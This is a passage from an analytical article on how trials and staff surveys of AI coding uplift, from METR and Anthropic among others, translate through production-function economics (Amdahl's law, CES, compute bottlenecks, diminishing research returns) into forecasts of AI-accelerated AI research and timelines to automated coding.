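The sample is also weak, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have had unusual views about AI. METR examined the seven respondents who gave at least two answers putting the gain in value at 10 times or more. In the two cases where it could see public results of their work, it was confident that they had overstated the gain. It doubted the answers of two more, lacked enough information about another two, and thought the last one's agents were doing an impressive amount of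 work but probably not producing ten times the value.

METR's staff reported smaller gains than any other group. METR tentatively suggests that its staff knew about the gap between what participants believed and what was measured in its first trial, and adjusted their answers towards the truth. They may instead have adjusted too far, or their work may differ from that of the other groups.

METR also checked people's estimates against what they said they would give up to keep AI tools. The median respondent would give up 29% of their salary to keep them for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers get most of the benefit when workers become more productive.

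### Anthropic's staff survey

AI companies have used much smaller surveys to make safety decisions. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described a survey of 16 technical staff about Claude Opus 4.6. They estimated that the model raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% (uplifts of 1.3 to 8 times, with a median of 2). METR guesses that people answering Anthropic's surveys think about the tasks they do now, which would make their answers overestimates of value.

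The survey's main purpose was to find out whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and supporting software. Anthropic reported that no participant thought it would meet that threshold, and used this as its main evidence that the model could not automate AI research.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several problems with this evidence. One was that the lowest probability staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answers as sixteen who thought it was zero. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

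Five of the 16 initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but not the people who had given reassuring answers. METR had no particular reason to think that Anthropic pressured anyone, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR noted in its original review that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a "no".

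The survey's wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. According to its introduction, Anthropic would use the survey to help rule out a higher safety level, and the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered both this and the small sample minor problems.

It was more concerned that people are poor judges of AI's effect on their work, and especially of what a new model could do with better tools. Staff could overestimate how much AI speeds them up today while underestimating what the model could soon do without human help, so the survey's errors may not all be in the same direction.

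METR also objected to the question itself, because a model that could run every experiment while people chose the research directions would not fully replace researchers but could still greatly accelerate AI progress. METR nevertheless agreed that catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this judgement on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had substantially automated a dangerous field of research.

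### When self-reports are useful

Self-reports are too biased to show whether AI has a small benefit. In METR's first trial, developers overestimated their speed ratio by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing METR's median survey answers of 1.4 to 2 by that factor gives 0.93 to 1.33, a range from a slight loss to a useful gain. This correction is doubtful, partly because the developers in the trial were estimating time rather than value.

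Self-reports are more useful for detecting large changes. Respondents to METR's survey put their uplift in value at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 for March 2027. If people exaggerate by the same factor every year, the proportional increase from 1.3 to 2 is accurate even though both numbers are too high. But METR asked about all three dates at once, so the increase may partly reflect respondents' belief that AI must have improved. Asking the same people each year would give better evidence, and METR plans to do this.

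People can also report facts about their work that outsiders can't easily observe, such as which tasks they would have skipped without AI. A forecaster can use those answers to convert a time saving into a rough estimate of value.

Staff reports may be almost the only evidence outsiders have about a company's unreleased models, but they are useful only if the company explains exactly what it asked. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity uplift from its unreleased model Mythos Preview without defining "productivity uplift". Redwood Research guessed that the serial researcher uplift was about 1.55 and that well-informed staff would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. Cotra says Anthropic staff have since reported a roughly twelvefold uplift. If that figure refers to new tasks, it would correspond to an uplift in value of only 4.8 under the assumptions of METR's engineer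 example.

Redwood Research would rather survey staff who understand these distinctions than a representative sample. METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, because they have a broader view of what the company gains. Both groups should give clearer answers than a typical employee, but people who follow AI forecasting closely may repeat forecasts they have read. A laboratory could check for this by including a few such people in a small randomised trial and comparing their estimates with the measured result.

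## From faster researchers to faster AI progress

Knowing exactly how much AI speeds up coding is not enough to work out how much it speeds up AI progress, because researchers also think, write and talk to each other, and they need computing power to test their ideas. A forecaster therefore has to estimate how much the coding speedup raises researchers' overall productivity, and then how much that gain speeds up AI progress. Trials of individual tasks measure neither effect, so forecasters rely on formulas from economics with roughly estimated parameters.

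### How much faster coding can help a researcher

The simplest formula is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a whole system gains when one part gets faster. If coding takes a share s of a researcher's time and AI makes it g times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, then

overall speedup = 1 / [(1 − s) + s/g]

If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, the researcher works 1.78 times as fast overall. Even if coding became instant, the researcher would work only twice as fast.

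Amdahl's law gives the uplift on old tasks, because it assumes the same mix of work as before. To allow for people using more code once it becomes cheap, economists use a production function, a formula that converts amounts of inputs into an amount of output. The most common is the Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = N^s × O^(1−s)

Y is research output, N is the amount of code and O is the amount of other work, measured as multiples of their levels before AI. The exponent s is again the share of time that coding took before AI. If s is 0.5, doubling the code raises output by 41%, however much code there already is.

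A more general formula allows extra code to lose its value quickly or slowly:

Y = [s × N^ρ + (1 − s) × O^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

This is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. When σ is below 1, the two are complements, so extra code is of limited use without more of the other work. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and extra code can largely make up for a lack of other work. The formula becomes Cobb-Douglas when σ is 1 and Amdahl's law when σ is 0, where researchers need code and other work in fixed proportions.

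If researchers divide their time in the most productive way, their uplift is

U = [s × g^(σ−1) + (1 − s)]^(1/(σ−1))

If a researcher spends half their time coding and coding becomes eight times faster, the researcher's uplift, U, is 1.78 if σ is 0, 2.18 if σ is 0.5, 2.83 if σ is 1 and 4.5 if σ is 2. Nobody knows σ, so even a perfect measurement of coding speed would leave a wide range for U.

### What eight times as much code implies

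Kwa partly avoids this problem by starting from the eightfold increase in code per contributor that Anthropic reported, instead of from the speed of coding. That increase, M, depends both on how fast people code and on how much of their time they now spend coding:

M = g × (share of time on coding now / share before AI)

In the Cobb-Douglas case, people keep spending the same share of their time on coding, so M equals g. If researchers spend half their time coding, the uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.83, assuming AI does not help with any other work.

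For other values of σ, Kwa calculates the coding speedup that would have led people to produce eight times as much code, and the resulting uplift.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Implied coding speedup | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
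| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes because two effects nearly cancel. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers have little use for more of it and spend less time coding. They would then produce eight times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast, which would also free up a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of their time coding, so a much smaller speedup is enough to explain the same increase in code.

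The cancellation is so close partly by luck. For σ near 1, the change in the logarithm of the uplift is approximately

s × (1 − s) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

The part in square brackets is zero when ln M is 2, or M is about 7.4, which happens to be close to Anthropic's figure of 8. If code output rose to 20 times its old level, the same method would give an uplift of 3.4 for a σ of 0.5 and 6.0 for a σ of 2. So the method will become less precise if Anthropic's code output keeps growing.

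The result is also much more sensitive to the share of time spent coding than to σ. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable. A 30% share would give a Cobb-Douglas uplift of 1.9, and a 70% share would give 4.3. Anthropic could narrow this range considerably by reporting how its researchers spent their time before AI.

Kwa also uses the calculation to argue that code and other work can't be strong complements. If σ were 0, researchers would not have written more than twice as much code even if coding had become instant, because they would have had no use for any more. Kwa considers it reasonable to assume that coding is less than 23 times as fast as before and that people still spend more than 17% of their time on it, which would put σ at 0.5 or higher. But this reasoning assumes that researchers write only as much code as is useful. Someone who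 already believes that σ is low could conclude that researchers are writing too much code.

### Is the extra code worth as much as the old?

Kwa first drops the assumption that AI speeds up all code equally, because it probably helps most with low-stakes code. Kwa instead assumes that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code, and that the two kinds are poor substitutes for each other. The estimated uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66 if low-stakes code took between 30% and 90% of coding time before AI.

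A more serious objection is that AI may write more lines to do the same job. Kwa looked at ten developers in METR's first trial who had completed tasks both with and without AI. They added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when using AI. Adjusting for the central estimate of 1.83, which Kwa calls sketchy, would reduce Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4 times and the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08.

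Kwa replies that longer code can't explain most of the increase. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after that. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, and Kwa's impression is that the newer models are not much wordier than the older ones. This is a reasonable argument about the growth from 2.5 to 8 times, but the first 2.5-fold increase could still include a lot of padding, which would inflate the later figures too.

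Some of the new code may also be barely useful, because people write it only now that writing it takes so little time. Kwa points out that the CES formula already gives extra code a declining value, and that such code must still be worth at least the time people choose to spend on it. But if AI makes a program 25 times as fast to write, that minimum is only 4% of the time needed to write it by hand.

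Both replies depend on people using their time well. Kwa concedes they may not, because coding with AI can be more fun than other work, and expects this problem to get worse as uplift grows. Some of the code may also be unrelated to research. Anthropic's figure covers everyone who contributed code in the past year, including people who build products, and faster product development does not directly improve the next model.

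Nate Rush of METR, commenting on a draft of Kwa's analysis, agreed that a twofold uplift was plausible but thought Kwa was drawing too strong a conclusion from one metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times than 8, and Rush thinks the argument then fails. With a 2.5-fold increase, the Cobb-Douglas formula would give an uplift of about 1.6.

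Kwa concludes that the uplift from coding agents is probably above 2, with a central estimate of about 2.5. These figures leave out AI's help with other work. If AI made that work just 1.3 times as fast, the Cobb-Douglas estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa and Rush disagree more about the value of a line of code than about the formula. Anthropic could help settle that disagreement by checking how much of its new code is needed.

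### Adding computing power

Researchers at AI companies test most of their ideas by training models, usually smaller ones than they plan to release. This takes a great deal of computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model, and 10% went to final training runs.

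Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suggests a Cobb-Douglas formula with labour and experiment compute as the two inputs:

rate of research = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

Both inputs are multiples of what the company would have without AI. The exponents add up to 1, so making researchers twice as fast and giving them twice as much compute would double the rate of research. AI tools make researchers faster but don't supply more chips, so the compute input stays at 1. An uplift of 2.83 therefore raises the rate of research by a factor of 1.77, and doubling the rate would take an uplift of 3.5.

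This formula covers only research results, such as better algorithms. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to these and the remaining third to larger training runs, which faster researchers do not speed up. Hence

research acceleration = 2/3 × (rate of research) + 1/3

With this second step, an uplift of 2.83 speeds up overall progress by a factor of only 1.51, and doubling the pace of overall progress would take an uplift of 5.3. Kwa used the lower figure of 3.5 when discussing Anthropic's safety threshold. But that threshold is about the overall pace of progress, so 5.3 is the better comparison under Greenblatt's assumptions.

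Greenblatt is unsure about the exponents and considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too. They give very different answers.

| Labour exponent | Rate of research with an uplift of 2.83 | Overall progress with an uplift of 2.83 | Uplift needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.37 | 1.24 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.77 | 1.51 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.07 | 1.71 | 3.7 |

Company spending provides some evidence about the labour exponent because, as Cunningham and colleagues show, a company that minimises its costs will spend on each input in proportion to its exponent. They cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models, which suggests a labour exponent below 0.55. However, that cost includes the final training run, so salaries would be a larger share of research spending alone. Spending also reflects the benefit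 of hiring more people, which is smaller than the benefit of making the same people faster.

Anthropic has implied that labour matters even less. It estimated in April 2026 that doubling overall progress would require an uplift about ten times larger than the one it observed. If the observed uplift was the fourfold figure from its staff survey, the required uplift would be about 40, which corresponds to a labour exponent of about 0.25. Greenblatt is very sceptical of this, and notes that an uplift of only about 8 would be enough in a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Anthropic may instead have meant that its survey exaggerates uplift so much that the survey figure would have to reach 40 for progress to double.

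The distinction between speeding up researchers and speeding up progress also explains part of a gap between Anthropic's earlier statements. In February 2026 its staff reported a median uplift of 2 from Claude Opus 4.6, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the total speedup from coding models at 15–20%, as a comment on Redwood Research's post points out. Under Greenblatt's assumptions, an uplift of 2 would speed up overall progress by 31%, which is much closer to Amodei's guess. The rest of the gap could come from staff overestimating their own uplift.

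### Is computing power a hard limit?

In Greenblatt's formula, fast enough researchers could speed up research by any amount without more compute. Others expect a ceiling, because ideas eventually need testing and a company can run only so many tests. In the CES formula, whether there is a ceiling depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. The table keeps Greenblatt's weights of 0.55 and 0.45 and holds compute fixed.

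| Elasticity between labour and compute | Rate of research, uplift of 2.83 | Rate of research, uplift of 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.9 | 41 | None |
| 1 | 1.8 | 13 | None |
| 0.83 | 1.7 | 7.5 | 54 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For an uplift like Kwa's, the elasticity makes little difference unless it is close to zero, but it greatly affects forecasts of what will happen once AI can do nearly all of a researcher's work.

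In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Wages rose relative to the price of computing over that period. If companies responded by using much more compute per employee, that suggests compute can replace labour. From 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they estimate an elasticity of 2.58, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes.

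Whitfill and Wu then replaced the raw amount of compute with the number of experiments close to the size of its largest models that a company could afford, because researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about larger models. The cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies did not switch to using more labour. The estimated elasticity became −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that making researchers faster achieves nothing without more compute.

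The data can't show which version is right, and both estimates are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at most companies, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, so the second version can't be used to estimate the effect of a change. The first version's estimate is less stable than they suggest. They describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check, but calculating compute prices differently reduced that estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make labour and compute mild complements. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

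A software intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration in which AI systems improve their successors through better software alone. Epoch AI had argued that if labour and compute are complements, such an acceleration could last only until compute ran short. But in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, the research organisation Forethought calculates that with an elasticity of 0.83, unlimited AI labour would still make software progress about 30 times as fast. Equal weights for labour and compute give almost exactly this ceiling, whereas the table gives 54. So even if Epoch is right that a limit exists, it may be too high to matter for a long time.

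*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes a hypothetical laboratory with the usual compute but fewer researchers and less time. It argues that anyone who expects this laboratory to make much less progress should expect one with many fast AI researchers to make much more. The first expectation is convincing, but the second doesn't follow if labour and compute are complements. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, making researchers ten times slower would cut the rate of research to 17% of normal, while making them ten times faster would only double it.

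Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, argues that the tasks AI can't do tightly limit how much it can speed up research. In his model, presented in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025), a laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines, which do different tasks. Jones assumes that machines account for a third of spending and that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, based on earlier estimates for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. Even if machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, research would be only 2.25 times as fast.

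The ceiling rises quickly as AI takes over more of the tasks people do, from 4 times if it takes over a quarter of them to 225 times if it takes over 90%. Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this into a model where the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks as AI improves. In that model, Jones's low ceilings are temporary. But by design, the model excludes experiment compute, so it does not address Epoch's argument.

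Jones's elasticity may not apply to AI research. The earlier estimates were based on how people work with each other in teams, not with machines. Jones also expects the effect of AI to vary between fields. Very capable AI could multiply progress in mathematics, where nearly all the work is thinking, but would do much less for particle physics, which depends on experiments; AI research needs plenty of both thinking and experiments.

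Better thinking might reduce the number of experiments that researchers need. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems plan and learn from machine-learning experiments, found that Claude Opus 5.0 used its experiment compute more efficiently when it generated more text while working. In the most extreme setting, where it had to keep thinking between experiments, it was 1.38 times as efficient as at its normal maximum effort. However, the confidence interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is consistent with no improvement, and the total cost was 53% higher.

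AI labour also uses chips that could run experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If that share becomes large, the company will have to choose between running more AI researchers and running more experiments, so a forecast that treats experiment compute as fixed would overstate the benefit of AI labour.

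Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the debate rests on shaky data and assumptions. The most direct experiment would give teams within a laboratory randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. This would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. Suppose that doubling both inputs doubles progress. If doubling either input alone would add almost nothing, the elasticity is near zero. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling labour alone would add 46% to progress and doubling compute alone would add 37%. The answers would be guesses, but managers at AI companies make decisions about this trade-off all the time.

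### Diminishing returns to research

All the conversions so far give the immediate effect of faster researchers. The effect changes over time because researchers find the easiest improvements first. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has required more and more research. Economists often describe this with the equation

dA/dt = c × R^λ × A^(1−β)

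A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can reach the same capability with half the training compute. R is research effort, which combines labour and experiment compute, and c is a constant. λ measures how strongly progress responds to extra effort at a given moment, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as efficiency rises.

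The ratio r = λ/β measures the long-run return to research effort. If effort grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows r times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which gives an r of about 1.

A one-off increase in research effort therefore raises the pace of progress only temporarily. Suppose λ and β are both 1, and research effort would triple every year without AI. The table compares AI that doubles effort once with AI that adds a further doubling every year. The figures are the pace of algorithmic progress relative to a world without AI.

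| Time since AI's effect began | One doubling of effort | A further doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 1 year | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 2 years | 1.06 | 1.6 |
| Long run | 1.0 | 1.63 |

The single doubling leaves the company about seven and a half months ahead of where it would have been, but eventually improving no faster than before. Only AI that keeps adding to research effort produces a lasting acceleration. A trial measures uplift at one point in time, so even a perfect trial in a laboratory could not show whether a faster pace would last.

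Diminishing returns also complicate one of Kwa's warnings. If a company's compute grew eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, its research effort would be 5.1 times as large by Greenblatt's formula. Kwa describes this as progress 5.1 times as fast, but growth in effort is not the same as growth in the pace of progress. If effort has to triple every year to keep the pace steady, it has to grow ninefold in two years. Hiring, which Kwa's figure leaves out, would close some of the gap between 5.1 and nine.

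Some improvements also run out. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that uses chips at 50% of their potential, so its efficiency can at most double. If AI is good at this kind of optimisation but not at inventing better training methods, progress could speed up for a while and then stall, for the same reason that Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup of a researcher who only codes faster.

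### When AI supplies its own growth in research effort

Better AI makes research more productive, which leads to better AI, so AI progress could keep research effort growing. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that progress would keep accelerating without more people or compute if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%.

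Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is no more than about 9% per point of the index. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. If Anthropic's researchers went from no uplift to the fourfold uplift they reported over that period, their uplift grew by 9% per point. Using Greenblatt's exponents to convert the fourfold uplift into a rate of research lowers the figure to about 5%. However, these are averages over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been growing, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

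If AI could do all AI research, labour would grow with software efficiency, and progress would accelerate whenever r is above 1. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for three areas of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9. Using their estimates, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before, and that progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

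This depends on compute not limiting progress and on r staying high, and the estimates of r are very uncertain. The 90% intervals for the three areas are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the third excludes values below 1. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting authors on published papers, which could bias the results in either direction. Companies were also rapidly adding compute during the study period. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from that extra compute, in which case r would be lower if only AI labour were growing.

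On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates such an explosion with compute held constant and a range of assumptions about diminishing returns and bottlenecks. It gives about a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same period.

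## Putting trial evidence into a forecast

A forecast of AI-accelerated research needs estimates of how much AI helps researchers today and how fast that help is growing. Trials could supply both, but so far forecasters have taken their numbers mainly from surveys and their own judgement, and used trials as a rough check.

### A pilot survey of forecasters

In August 2025, a month after publishing its trial of 16 developers, METR reported a pilot survey run with the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events of all kinds, how likely AI progress was to speed up threefold.

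The survey measured progress by effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. If a new model uses twice the compute of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold. Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by at least the same factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018.

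| Assumption | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

METR concludes that seeing how AI performs on month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement. But the experts' median hardly moved, so the agreement came from the superforecasters changing their minds. METR also warns that some medians are fragile, because participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on several questions.

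Participants' forecasts changed little when they were asked to assume that AI would beat people on RE-Bench, a set of day-long AI research tasks, because many already expected this by 2027. When asked to assume that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, the experts in the survey thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

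The two groups disagreed far more about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling in a year, the experts' median forecast was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even under an assumed threefold or tenfold acceleration, so measuring research acceleration perfectly would not have closed it.

None of the assumptions METR reports concerned a measured change in people's productivity, so the pilot can't show whether the developer trial changed anyone's forecast. The trial probably shouldn't have changed forecasts much on this question. Under Greenblatt's assumptions about labour and compute, tripling the pace of AI progress requires about a 12-fold researcher uplift. If coding takes half of researchers' time and AI helps with nothing else, coding would have to become about 150 times as fast. The difference between AI making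 coding 19% slower and 19% faster in early 2025 is small compared with that speedup.

### Starting values in timeline models

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will reach a milestone it calls Automated Coder, roughly the point where AI could replace a leading company's entire coding staff. Its December 2025 model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), relied on METR's time horizons. The developer trial appeared only in a footnote, which cited it and an Anthropic survey as evidence that the true acceleration was unclear. Researchers in the survey reported productivity gains of over 100%.

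Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, wrote that coding uplift would be a much better trend to extrapolate if someone had run a high-quality study of it every six months. Without such studies, the group kept using time horizons. New time-horizon data helped move Kokotajlo's median date for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

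By mid-2026, the AI Futures Project was giving coding uplift more weight than time horizons or company revenue. In the simplest version of its method, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If it doubles every D months, then

months to Automated Coder = D × log₂[(U_AC − 1) / (U_now − 1)]

where U_now is the coding uplift today and U_AC is the uplift at the milestone. Kokotajlo's median values are 2 for today's uplift, 20 for the milestone and five months for D, which give a wait of 21 months.

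Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the speed ratio for the new developers in METR's second trial, as something like a lower bound on today's uplift, because developers who expected the most from AI tended to stay out of that trial. The other evidence includes the average of 4 from Anthropic's April staff survey and a private estimate by Greenblatt of 1.7 for research labour as a whole. The choice among these numbers matters a great deal:

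| Uplift today | Source | Months to Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | METR's second trial, new developers | 44 |
| 1.2 | METR's second trial, returning developers | 33 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey | 13 |

The formula is very sensitive when uplift is close to 1, as it has been in METR's trials. The interval for the new developers runs from 0.92 to 1.18. An uplift of 1.18 gives 34 months, but a value of 1 or below gives no answer because there is no benefit from AI to double. The first trial's 0.84 therefore can't be used in this formula, even if it is accurate. Trials will be more useful as starting values once they find large speedups.

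The growth rate comes from surveys too. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 in September 2025 and an uplift of 4 seven months later, so uplift minus 1 doubled every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthens this doubling time to about 3.5 months because the second survey concerned an unusually strong model. It argues that staff exaggeration doesn't matter much unless it has been growing.

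That is right if staff always exaggerate the gain by the same factor, but not if the constant factor applies to their speed. If they overstate their speed by a factor of 1.2, the corrected answers are 1.04 and 3.3, and the doubling time falls from 2 months to 1.2. If the factor is 1.5, as in METR's first trial, the September answer becomes a slowdown. The surveys also differed, since the September figure is a median among heavy users of Claude Code and the April one is a geometric mean. Kokotajlo's figure of five months is longer than any of these, partly because he defers to colleagues who think growth has been slower.

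The group's three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo finds somewhat reassuring. The group admits it may have subconsciously chosen values that confirmed its existing views.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a model that Kwa built with 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's. Kwa distrusted the larger model's reliance on time horizons, because one assumption about their growth could move the date of Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In Kwa's version, AI does a fraction f of research tasks and people divide their time among the rest, so

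uplift = 1 / (1 − f)

Kwa assumes that f was between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, an uplift of 1.33 to 2. These values are "basically educated guesses" drawn from other models and conversations. This kind of uplift is more like adding staff than speeding up existing staff, so Kwa gives labour a smaller exponent than Greenblatt does, at most 0.35. With Kwa's ranges, AI was speeding up research by between 3% and 27%.

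Kwa lists uplift trials as one way to estimate f, along with transcripts of AI use and staff surveys. But the starting value of f has only a modest effect on the forecast date. The date depends most on how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how much more capable AI must become to automate the next share of the work. A single trial provides little evidence about either, though several trials over time, with similar people and tasks, would help estimate the second.

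### How much weight a small trial deserves

One argument for anchoring a forecast on a trial is that intuition can be badly wrong. In METR's first trial, both developers and outside experts misjudged even the direction of AI's effect. A forecaster who sets the result aside because a laboratory feels different is relying on the same intuitions that proved wrong in that trial. On this view, forecasters should start from the measured ratio, and if they depart from it, they should name the difference that justifies doing so and estimate its size.

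Critics reply that the trial's people, tasks and tools all differ from those in a frontier laboratory, and that most of these differences would make the speedup larger there. If so, the errors would not cancel out, and a forecast anchored to the trial result would be too low even though it looked rigorous.

Both positions fit into one calculation. Suppose a laboratory's staff say they work four times as fast with AI, which becomes 2.7 after dividing by 1.5 for exaggeration. A forecaster gives the logarithm of that figure a standard deviation of 0.5. The trial evidence is the returning developers' speed ratio of 1.22. To combine the two, the forecaster averages the logarithms, with weights proportional to 1/variance. For the trial,

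variance = (sampling error)² + (variation between settings)² + (uncertainty about newer tools)²

| What the forecaster allows for | Weight on the trial | Combined speed ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error only | 92% | 1.3 |
| Also variation between settings (τ = 0.26) | 74% | 1.5 |
| Also newer tools changing the ratio by a factor of 2 either way (one standard deviation) | 31% | 2.1 |

So two forecasters can fully accept the trial's result and still disagree about whether coding is 1.3 or 2.1 times as fast. The last row is also too cautious, because it treats newer tools as being as likely to have reduced the speedup as to have increased it. Adjusting the trial's estimate upwards first to account for newer tools would raise the answer. In July 2025 the trial was a good starting point for forecasts about experienced developers on mature projects, but the critics are right that it isn't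 one for a laboratory in late 2026.

The trial's main lesson may instead be about people's judgement. AI companies replace their tools every few months, but the people assessing the tools change little, so the gap between believed and measured effects may outlast the slowdown. A biology trial supports this. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters what percentage of novices would complete three laboratory tasks. The median forecast was 12% for novices with only the internet and 27% for those who also had AI. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%.

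Forecasters have underestimated AI progress on benchmarks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. People may underestimate what models can do by themselves while overestimating how much models help their users.

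Not all users overestimate how much AI speeds them up, as the freelancers in Peng's trial showed. A forecaster would therefore do better to widen the range around each self-reported speedup, mostly downwards, than to divide every one by 1.5.

### Why the same result leaves people divided

METR has described its second trial in two ways. The February update calls the data an unreliable signal, while METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that they suggest newer models "cause material acceleration". These descriptions are compatible, since the trial can be informative about the direction of the effect but not its size. But readers will remember whichever description fits their existing expectations about AI progress.

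In July 2025, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society to discuss automating AI research. Toner and colleagues report that participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that levels off much earlier. They often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation works. The table applies each picture to a hypothetical trial that finds a tenfold speedup in coding.

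| Picture | What happens as AI improves | What a tenfold coding speedup would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI does a growing share of research, and each improvement speeds up the next | An early stage of a much larger acceleration |
| Fizzle | AI does a growing share, but the gains are too small to keep compounding | A real gain that soon levels off |
| Amdahl's law | Some work resists automation and holds up everything else | The delays move to other work |
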